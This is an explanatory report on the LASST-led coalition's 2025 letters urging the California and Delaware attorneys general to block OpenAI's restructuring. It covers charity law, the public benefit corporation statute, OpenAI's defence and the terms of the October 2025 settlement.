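# The LASST letters to the California and Delaware attorneys general on OpenAI's restructuring

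## What was OpenAI proposing, and why could two attorneys general stop it?

In April and May 2025, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small American legal nonprofit, and several partners wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. A charity controlled OpenAI at the time. OpenAI's leaders planned to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company that the charity would no longer run, and LASST and its partners urged the attorneys general to prevent this. In October 2025, the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead on about twenty conditions.

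The dispute is a matter of charity law. The two attorneys general had a say in how OpenAI organised itself because its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015.

### A charity that managed a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its legal name was OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) until October 2025, when it became the OpenAI Foundation. The first of the letters, Not For Private Gain (2025), written by a coalition of the same name, recounts that the founders were worried about Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. They thought a company that answers to shareholders was the wrong owner for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donors paid for the early research. OpenAI (2024)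 put their cash gifts at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk, while the coalition put them at $130.5 million.

A charity's founders write its purpose into the certificate of incorporation, the founding document they file with the state. The charity's money and property must serve that purpose. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with LASST's founder, host Rob Wiblin read out the OpenAI nonprofit's certificate as it stood in 2020. The purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" (the mission), and research is one listed means to it. The certificate irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to that purpose and bars any private person from profiting from its income or assets.

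Directors of a charity also have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put a particular beneficiary or purpose ahead of other interests. They owe it to the charity's purpose, whereas directors of an ordinary company owe it to the corporation and its stockholders. In the leading Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's Supreme Court held that those who control a foundation with a limited charitable purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

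By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted. They estimated that building AGI would cost on the order of $10 billion. The nonprofit therefore created a commercial company that could take money from investors. This company was at first a limited partnership and later a limited liability company (the LLC). OpenAI reports that it raised over $100 million in a first round, followed by $1 billion from Microsoft.

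The nonprofit controlled this company as well as owning shares in it, because it wholly owned the company's manager, OpenAI GP LLC. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, recorded in May 2025, that the nonprofit's board could itself have stopped the company from releasing a model that looked unsafe.

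Several further rules surrounded that power:

- The LLC's operating agreement, the contract that governed it, put the mission first. In a passage that Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted in the second letter, the company's duties to the mission and to OpenAI's Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The Charter is OpenAI's published statement of principles. The full agreement was not public, so outsiders knew it only from what OpenAI had posted.
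- A profit cap limited what investors could earn. Anything above it belonged to the nonprofit.
- Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.
- AGI itself, if OpenAI built it, was for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not extend to it.

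Altman listed most of these features to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 as the reason OpenAI would stay focused on its mission.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a different plan. The LLC would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, with ordinary shares and the mission as its stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the LLC for shares in the PBC, at a value that independent financial advisers would set. It would also hire staff to pursue charitable work in "sectors such as health care, education, and science". The post did not reserve any power over the business for the nonprofit. Whitmer read the plan as making the nonprofit only a minority shareholder, which seems the natural reading.

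OpenAI said it wanted to restructure mainly to raise money. Rival companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors willing to put in sums on that scale wanted conventional equity. OpenAI also said the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, and made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the company. It expected the change to make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced charities in history.

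### What a public benefit corporation is

Delaware, where a large share of American companies incorporate, created the public benefit corporation in 2013 and made it easier to adopt in 2020. It differs from an ordinary corporation in what its directors may and must consider. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may weigh the interests of workers, customers or the public only so far as this also serves the stockholders' financial interests. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2026) requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

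The statute requires directors to balance the public benefit with other interests, but it does not put the benefit first, as the LLC's operating agreement did, and it lets the directors decide how to weigh it. It also gives the public no claim against the directors, who owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. If the directors neglect the public benefit in favour of profit, only stockholders who together hold a large enough stake (Whitmer puts it at 2 per cent or more) can take them to court over the balance.

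There was also very little case law on what balancing means. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe a ruling of 29 July 2026 as the first to address the fiduciary duties of a public benefit corporation's directors. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that such a company's board, unlike an ordinary board, does not have to seek the best price for stockholders when it sells control. The ruling came nine months after OpenAI's restructuring closed, so through 2024 and 2025 both sides were arguing from the text of the statute.

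In 2019, someone on an internet forum asked Brockman why OpenAI's new company was not a public benefit corporation. Brockman replied that OpenAI had needed to write its own rules, and gave three: a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns, and full control by the nonprofit. The December 2024 plan called for a public benefit corporation but did not promise to keep any of these rules.

### Who can hold a charity to its purpose

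Stockholders police an ordinary company because they lose money when its directors misbehave. A charity has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries are often a loose class of people who may not know they are beneficiaries, so American law gives the job of policing charities to the state. Practically every state attorney general has this role, which Evelyn Brody, a scholar of nonprofit law, traces to the English idea of the sovereign as father of the country, which lawyers still call *parens patriae*.

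The Delaware attorney general's authority comes from court decisions rather than a detailed code. *Oberly v. Kirby* made the attorney general responsible for protecting a charity's beneficiaries, and Delaware Courts (2026) cited it again in April 2026, in a case about when a private foundation had elected its sole director. Delaware had jurisdiction over OpenAI because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and California had jurisdiction because the nonprofit holds its charitable assets in California. The California Government Code gives the state's attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation, and protecting their assets.

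Brody points out that the public a charity serves is often a narrower group that its founders chose, rather than the general public. OpenAI's founders chose everybody, which is about as broad as that group can be. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the announcement that closed the review, described Attorney General Kathleen Jennings as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "i.e., 'all of humanity'".

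However, courts generally let only the attorney general and a few insiders, such as a fellow trustee, sue over a charity's purpose, partly because a charity that had to answer every dissatisfied member of the public in court would have little money left for its work. Courts make an exception for people with a "special interest" in the charity, but they read it narrowly. CALI's casebook chapter *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* includes a case in which an heir, alumni donors and students sued Yale University, claiming such an interest. The trial court dismissed the suit for lack of standing, the legal right to bring a claim, and the appeals court agreed. If a university's students and donors do not qualify, a ChatGPT user worried about AGI has little prospect of doing so.

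There are ways around the rule, but an outside group couldn't count on any of them. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, suggested in *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI* that a judge who thought an attorney general was failing to act for political reasons could appoint a special interest party instead. Musk, who had donated to the nonprofit and later founded a competitor, sued OpenAI himself and also asked California for permission to sue in the state's name. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office refused in April 2025, noting Musk's personal and financial interest in the outcome.

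That left the two attorneys general as the officials with the clearest power to contest the plan. Their authority was over the nonprofit's directors, and it extended to the LLC only because those directors managed it. OpenAI could not carry out its plan unless the directors agreed to give up that management in return for shares. An attorney general could investigate that decision, with power to demand documents, and challenge it in court as a breach of duty. Once the nonprofit gave up control of the company, the attorneys general would lose most of their authority over it, a point the coalition emphasized in its letters.

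Both attorneys general were already looking into the restructuring when the letters arrived. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI intended to convert. That was more than two months before OpenAI published its plan and six months before the first letter. Her office retained outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company, and worked with Bonta's office.

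### LASST and its co-signers

Whitmer founded LASST in 2024 after more than 15 years as a commercial litigator, many of them as a partner at Quinn Emanuel. LASST, a tax-exempt charity in New York, works through the courts and public advocacy, mainly to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. Besides the OpenAI letters, it has organised briefs in litigation over the origins of COVID-19. It also runs a fund that pays the legal costs of people who blow the whistle on unsafe AI. AIWI's *LASST* describes the fund for prospective applicants.

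Whitmer wrote the April letter chiefly with Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group. Nathan Calvin, also of Encode AI, signed it too. LASST had already helped write Encode's friend-of-the-court brief in Musk's lawsuit. Vivian Dong of LASST and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on public benefit corporations, joined Hedley, Whitmer and Calvin for the second letter.

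LASST wrote these letters jointly with others, asking the two attorneys general to use powers that the writers did not have. The letters were not lawsuits, and neither official was obliged to reply. In the April letter, the writers asked the attorneys general to demand answers from OpenAI about its plan, stop the plan, and keep the nonprofit in control.

The published April letter has 37 signatories, two of them organisations. Three are Nobel laureates: the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. Ten, counting Hedley, are former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Others include the corporate-law scholar Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig, both of Harvard, and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell. There are also people from a Catholic social-justice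 lobby, a children's advocacy institute and a youth organisation. The specialists matter more to the legal argument than the breadth of the list does, because Hart won his prize for work on contracts and several of the law professors study how companies are governed, which is what the dispute was about.

The main events ran as follows:

- **27 December 2024:** OpenAI publishes its plan for a PBC that would run the business.
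- **17 April 2025:** The coalition sends its first letter, and makes it public on 23 April.
- **5 May 2025:** OpenAI announces a revised plan, under which the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC.
- **12 May 2025:** The coalition writes again, asking what "control" would mean. It publishes this letter on 15 May.
- **27–28 October 2025:** California signs a Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI, Delaware issues a Statement of No Objection (together, the restructuring agreements), and the restructuring closes.
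- **November 2025:** The coalition compares the outcome with the original plan in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).
- **September 2026:** Not For Private Gain (2026) reviews how OpenAI has kept to the agreements so far.

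## Why did LASST and its co-signers say the plan broke OpenAI's duties, and how did OpenAI answer?

In April 2025, the coalition argued mainly that the nonprofit could not lawfully give up control of the company, whatever it received in return.

### The April letter

The argument starts from the nonprofit's purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Not For Private Gain stressed that building AGI is only one way to pursue this. Brockman said on a podcast in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In its Charter, OpenAI also promised to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI, and made the stop-and-assist commitment, a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. The directors could defend almost any change that brought in more money if the purpose were to build AGI,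 but they have to show why the public would be better off without the nonprofit in charge if the purpose is that AGI goes well for everyone.

The coalition also cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, the 1991 case on directors' "special duty", on the limits that apply to charities with a narrow purpose. The Delaware Supreme Court said that any action by such a charity that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to its goals is contrary to its certificate of incorporation and therefore *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. The court added in a footnote that approval by disinterested directors would not make such a transaction binding.

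The coalition argued that giving up control was a threat of this kind. Under the December 2024 plan, people with no enforceable duty to the public would decide how to develop and release AGI. Only the shareholders could sue them over this, and they would have a financial reason to favour profit.

The coalition argued that a fair price could not fix the plan, because no sum of money could now buy the influence over AGI that the nonprofit already had. It asked the attorneys general to imagine a nonprofit with the mission of making nuclear technology safe that, in 1943, sells control of the Manhattan Project to a for-profit company so that it can pursue other charitable work. The coalition also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state's attorney general sued to stop the Hershey charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in Hershey Foods. The court found that even a premium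 for control would be inadequate.

*Oberly v. Kirby* helps the coalition less than these quotations suggest. The attorney general lost a challenge to a family foundation's sale of its Alleghany shares back to Alleghany, a company in which all four of the foundation's directors owned large blocks of stock. The court found the deal fair. It also held that charitable corporations come under corporate law, which is more flexible than trust law, and that courts cannot second-guess the wisdom of their directors' facially valid decisions.

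Directors who stand to gain from a transaction must prove that it is entirely fair, but if independent directors approve it, the attorney general must prove the case against it. It therefore mattered which directors had taken part in the decision and whether any of them would receive shares in the new company, and the coalition asked about both.

An attorney general who sued might therefore have had to prove that the nonprofit's loss of control threatened the mission, while the board argued that it needed the money to stay at the frontier of AI. The December plan still looked vulnerable because it would have moved the nonprofit from running an AGI company to general charitable work. But the precedents concerned a family's shareholdings and a chocolate company, so it was unclear how a court would apply them to OpenAI.

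The coalition listed six safeguards in OpenAI's existing structure that the restructuring put at risk. The table shows how the coalition assessed the December plan and the revised plan that OpenAI announced in May.

| Safeguard | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | No | No by default |
| Leaders have a duty to advance that purpose, and the attorneys general can enforce it | No | No by default |
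| A cap limits investors' profits, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Rumoured no | No |
| OpenAI commits to a majority-independent board | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Unknown | Unknown |

The coalition asked the attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI, including what had changed since Altman praised most of these safeguards to the Senate in 2023. It also asked them to stop the restructuring and preserve all six safeguards.

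It also wanted a stronger board, because the safeguards "were apparently not enough to prevent management from pushing to remove them". It said the attorneys general should remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision. It wanted a majority of the board to have no financial interest in the company, and the board to have the expertise, staff and information to oversee a business worth $300 billion.

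### The revised plan and the second letter

Under the revised plan, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May, the LLC would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would keep control and own a large block of the PBC's shares. The PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit. Altman told employees that the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

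OpenAI also announced that it would end the profit cap. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. He said OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. The coalition disagreed. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, quoted Hedley as saying the announcement had "little impact" on the coalition's concerns. In its second letter, of 12 May, Not For Private Gain called the change a possible step in the right direction, but argued that "control" of a PBC would be much weaker than the control the nonprofit already had. OpenAI had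 published so few details that the coalition had to assess what Delaware law would provide by default.

Its most basic objection was that the PBC's directors would only have to balance the mission against other interests, whereas the LLC had to put the mission first. Giving the PBC the same mission would not change this. Letting the nonprofit choose the directors would not change it either, because directors owe the same duties no matter who elects them.

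The coalition also argued that a controlling shareholder has less power than a manager. Because the nonprofit managed the LLC, it could make or overrule the company's decisions itself. A shareholder with most of the votes mainly elects directors, can sometimes remove them, and votes on fundamental transactions such as mergers. The coalition quoted the Delaware Supreme Court, which said shareholders' control is "often latent and indirect in form". At the time, press reports suggested that OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit could remove the PBC's directors.

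Weakening the nonprofit's control would also weaken state oversight, because the attorneys general can reach the company only through the powers of the nonprofit's board. If the board no longer decides whether to release a model, an attorney general cannot take the board to court over a bad decision.

Some of these objections depended on terms that OpenAI had not yet made public. In mid-May the coalition did not know whether most of the PBC's directors would be independent, whether the PBC would adopt the Charter, or exactly what voting rights the nonprofit would have. OpenAI could settle those objections by publishing good terms. The objection about duties was based on the statute, and would stand unless OpenAI wrote something different into the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

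### One decision under two sets of rules

Suppose OpenAI has a model ready that would earn billions of dollars. Its safety staff see a small but real chance that the model will help someone cause serious harm, and they want six more months of testing. A director chosen by the nonprofit has to vote on the delay.

Under the LLC's rules, the nonprofit's board makes the final decision, and its directors must ask what best serves the mission. They can consider lost revenue only to the extent that it affects the mission, for instance if the money would have paid for safety research. If they conclude that humanity is better off with the delay, they must delay, even if investors lose a great deal. Investors in the LLC signed agreements accepting this. The board can stop managers who try to release the model anyway, and an attorney general can challenge the board for breach of duty if it puts revenue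 first.

Under default PBC law, the director has to weigh the cost to stockholders, the interests of people the model might harm, and the public benefit. The statute does not rank them. The director may vote to delay the model, or to release it because the risk is small and the cost of waiting is large. A court would probably uphold either decision if the director was well informed and had nothing personal to gain.

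If the PBC's board votes for release, the nonprofit cannot reverse the vote. It can replace the directors, if it has that power, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that the new directors would have the same facts and duties, and might make the same decision. An attorney general could ask why the nonprofit had not acted, but could not sue the PBC's directors for striking the balance badly. The nonprofit could sue them itself, as a large stockholder, but the suit would probably come too late to stop the release, and the coalition knew of no reported case in which a shareholder had enforced a PBC's public benefit.

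The coalition's point about replacement directors is somewhat too pessimistic. Because the law gives directors so much discretion, the nonprofit could look for people who would favour caution in a case like this, and they could lawfully vote for the delay. In *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, the written summary of its interview with Whitmer, 80,000 Hours went further than the coalition, claiming that by default PBC directors "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits". The statute does not support that. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) were more accurate in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, writing that Delaware law permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit chose its members. In this example, the LLC's rules require the delay if it best serves the mission, while default PBC law only allows it.

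### The changes the coalition wanted

The second letter contained three proposals:

- **(1)** The PBC's certificate of incorporation should state that its directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, and that all other interests, including shareholders', come second.
- **(2a)** The nonprofit should have, by contract, at least the powers it had under the LLC's operating agreement, including the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives. These powers should be safe from later amendment or dilution.
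- **(2b)** Alternatively, the certificate should create another way to enforce the duty, at least as independent and robust as the attorneys general's oversight.

The coalition asked for (1) and either (2a) or (2b). In the example above, (1) would oblige the director to vote for the delay if the mission required it, and (2a) or (2b) would give someone the means to enforce that obligation. Dorff and Whitmer later suggested that an independent commission of AI experts could enforce it.

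The coalition pointed out that Delaware lets a company's certificate regulate its directors' powers if the terms don't conflict with state law. It was less clear whether a certificate could put the public benefit first in every decision, because the PBC statute requires directors to balance it against other interests.

None of the proposals covered the profit cap or the ownership of AGI. The coalition wrote that abandoning these could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors, but it considered an enforceable duty to the mission more important.

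### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's fullest statement of its case is *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter that its lawyers sent to Bonta on 15 May. They were answering the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), not LASST, but many of the arguments overlap. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had sent that petition to Bonta on 9 April, before the coalition's first letter.

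The lawyers added that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent for significant decisions, including a sale of the company or a change to the mission. These details settled one of the coalition's doubts and met part of request (2a). In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), an article in the newsletter Obsolete, Whitmer welcomed the power to hire and fire directors but called it "a far cry from the direct control of the LLC".

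The coalition had the stronger argument about duties, and the lawyers did less to answer that objection. They wrote that the PBC would pursue the mission under the nonprofit's control, "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise [the LLC] does today". But they acknowledged that the LLC's duty to the mission took precedence over profit, while the PBC's directors "must balance three interests". They presented this balancing as an advantage because it would make the company accountable to investors, but did not explain how it would keep the mission first.

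OpenAI made a stronger business case that it needed ordinary shares to keep up with richer rivals. Its lawyers cited plans by Meta to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and by Google to spend $75 billion. They said that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that the structure change. Obsolete's reporter thought this contradicted an earlier Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed, but a round can be oversubscribed even if the company's structure puts some investors off. OpenAI also needed shares to attract and keep staff. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would control AGI.

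Not For Private Gain had answered a version of this argument in April. It argued that keeping OpenAI ahead serves the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI building AGI than with a competitor building it. The best reason to think so, it said, was OpenAI's legal duty to the public, which the December plan would have removed. The coalition did not think OpenAI's conduct was a good enough reason by itself. It cited reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and had never given its safety team the 20 per cent of computing power it had promised. This happened while the nonprofit was in control, so it is also evidence that the old structure worked badly. The coalition conceded in a footnote that readers might see it that way, and replied that the remedy was to enforce the duty.

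The coalition had also asked why OpenAI could not raise money while keeping nonprofit control. Investors were unhappy with the profit cap, which OpenAI could remove without changing who ran the company. Events in May supported the coalition on this point. Altman said that the revised plan worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reports that Altman also said the Japanese investor SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion.

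It is less clear how much nonprofit control investors would have accepted. Obsolete reported that SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" from the company's perspective. SoftBank may never have minded nonprofit control much, or it may not have expected the new version to constrain OpenAI.

OpenAI also argued that the restructuring would make the nonprofit much richer. The coalition objected in April that the nonprofit would only exchange one valuable stake for another, and that OpenAI had not valued the control the nonprofit would lose. That seems right, but OpenAI had a point about timing. A charity can sell shares when it needs money, while the nonprofit would receive no profits from the LLC for years, as calculated by the San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners, who opposed the plan. The nonprofit gave away about $2.6 million in the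 latest year for which the coalition had figures.

More money would not have made the December plan lawful if the nonprofit was abandoning its purpose to get it. The revised plan was easier to defend on this point because the nonprofit would both do its charitable work and control the PBC.

### Public Citizen's alternative

Some critics wanted to take the assets away from the nonprofit. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had been writing to Bonta about OpenAI since January 2024. After Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, the group asked both attorneys general, in *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, to dissolve the nonprofit and make OpenAI pay a new charity with no ties to the company. Public Citizen valued the nonprofit's assets at well over $30 billion.

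Public Citizen pointed first to November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman, then reinstated him within days under pressure from employees and investors. Several directors who had voted to fire him left the board. Public Citizen concluded that the company now controlled the nonprofit, so the board could neither bargain hard over the price of the nonprofit's control over the company nor run a huge charity independently.

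The San Francisco Foundation's group also wanted independent charities to receive the assets. It valued the assets at no less than $97.4 billion, which Musk and other investors had offered for them in February 2025. It cited a precedent from the 1990s, when regulators required nonprofit health providers that were converting into companies to fund independent foundations. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit was not converting into a company and that the earlier cases relied on a statute about health facilities.

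LASST and its partners wanted the nonprofit to keep running the company, with a better board. An independent charity with tens of billions of dollars could do a great deal of good, but it could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. Public Citizen's account of the board is still a serious problem for LASST's approach, because control protects the public only if the directors are willing to use it, and these directors had proposed giving it up. The coalition tried to address this by asking for independent directors and a well-staffed board, but an attorney general can more easily give a board the power to halt a release than make it willing to do so.

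## What did the attorneys general require, and how does the final structure compare?

Bonta and Jennings negotiated with OpenAI over the revised plan from May to October 2025. In September they wrote in a joint letter to the company that its charitable mission requires it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. They treated the safety of OpenAI's products as a matter of charity law, and the final terms are strictest on safety.

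Neither attorney general formally approved the restructuring. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, Bonta agreed not to object to it provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board approved it. He reserved all other rights.

The memorandum binds OpenAI until both parties agree in writing to end it, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. Bonta could therefore sue over a broken term, such as a missing annual report, without proving that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duties. Jennings's Statement of No Objection contains nearly the same terms. Not For Private Gain later matched the two documents paragraph by paragraph, and the main difference is that California's also requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters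 in the state.

### Safety and security decisions

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI wrote this rule into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes the clause, which also protects directors from liability for following the rule.

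OpenAI's drafters seem to have treated the balancing required by the PBC statute as already done. The clause imposes the mission-only rule "having considered the appropriate balance" of the three interests. The July 2026 ruling on public benefit corporations concerned the sale of a company, so it did not settle whether this approach works.

In the earlier example of a profitable but risky model, a PBC director would now have to vote for the delay if it best served the mission. It is less clear which other decisions the rule covers, because OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security". Fried and Reiter expect safety and security issues to arise in many AI projects, so the rule would apply widely. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover other conflicts between profit and the mission, such as lobbying.

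The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also require safety measures from the PBC and halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Under the memorandum, a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions, in line with its practice before the restructuring. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's powers, so outsiders do not know exactly what the committee can veto.

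The committee's chair attends the PBC's board meetings as an observer but may not be a PBC director. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, kept the post, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The other three members at the time, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, also sat on the PBC's board.

### Control of the PBC's board

The nonprofit holds Class N stock in the PBC, which gives it the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. According to Fried and Reiter, the nonprofit has a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns even one Class N share. It could therefore keep control of the board even if it sold its ordinary shares or new investors diluted them.

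The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company, issue more Class N stock, or amend its certificate in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder. The nonprofit's board can still give up the Class N stock. That would presumably count as a change of control, which requires advance notice to the attorneys general.

A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's board decides who meets this test. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI already described some directors as independent despite their ties to it through other organisations.

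When the restructuring closed, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also made up the whole PBC board, and only one of the seven has to leave the PBC board within a year. The coalition warned that the power to fire PBC directors would mean little if the people holding it were loyal mainly to the PBC. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the nonprofit's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

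Fried and Reiter, by contrast, think the overlap leaves people with a duty to the mission in direct control of the company, much as they were under the LLC. They are right about the formal powers, but the coalition's concern remains because the same people owe different duties in each role. The attorneys general's remedy is annual training on those duties, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

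### State oversight and the Charter

Senior PBC staff must be available to meet with Bonta's office at least quarterly, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. Bonta can hire experts to review these proposals at the nonprofit's expense.

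Two other terms make oversight easier. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of public benefit corporations. It must also give the nonprofit the research, technology and staff that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The California memorandum requires the PBC to "publish" OpenAI's Charter, which it describes as the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. This condition is weaker than some accounts suggest. 80,000 Hours described the Charter, including the stop-and-assist commitment, as "binding", and Not For Private Gain wrote that the PBC had to adopt it. Not For Private Gain also acknowledged that the stop-and-assist commitment would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and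 it is not.

### How the structures compare

The table is based on Not For Private Gain's November 2025 comparison, except for the stop-and-assist entry, which reflects the wording of the California memorandum.

| | LLC, 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit control | Full management | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints and can remove PBC directors; approves safety and security decisions |
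| State oversight | Through the nonprofit's management of the LLC | Almost none over the company | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the restructuring agreements |
| Majority-independent board | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Not mentioned | Still in the published Charter, but not in the certificate |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% in 2023, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

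Fried and Reiter consider the new structure very similar to the old one, apart from the end of the profit cap. Not For Private Gain called the nonprofit's loss of management control "a significant downgrade". They disagree partly because they ask different questions. Fried and Reiter focus on the risk to investors, so they ask whether directors are free to sacrifice profit, which directors can do under both structures. Not For Private Gain wanted directors to have a duty to put the mission first, and they no longer have that duty outside safety and security.

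Measured against the three proposals in Not For Private Gain's letter of 12 May, the results were mixed:

- **(1) A primary duty to the mission and Charter in the PBC's certificate: partly met.** The certificate puts the mission first on safety and security only.
- **(2a) At least the nonprofit's old powers, with protection against dilution: partly met.** The nonprofit can remove directors, and its powers are hard to dilute. However, it no longer manages the company, and the California memorandum does not give it power to fire executives, so it would have to act through the PBC's directors.
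- **(2b) An alternative way to enforce the duty, written into the certificate: refused, in effect.** Neither attorney general required one, although the restructuring agreements gave both officials new rights of their own.

Because (1) was essential to the coalition's request, the outcome fell short of it.

### The nonprofit's stake

In January 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering a stake of about $30 billion for the nonprofit. That was 19 per cent of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or 9 per cent at the $340 billion valuation it was then seeking. The nonprofit ended up with 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, which implies a total valuation of $500 billion.

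Much of the increase from $30 billion to $130 billion came from OpenAI's rising valuation. A 26 per cent stake would have been worth $41 billion at the lower of the two earlier valuations and $88 billion at the higher. But the nonprofit also received a larger share of the company, about 1.4 to 3 times the share reported in January.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant pays out if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the PBC issued no new shares by then, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would get.

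Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed over caution, even in the SSC's decisions about releasing models. OpenAI's description suggests that only the share price at the end of the 15 years counts, so the nonprofit would gain nothing from a rapid rise that did not last. It would still have a financial reason to want very fast growth.

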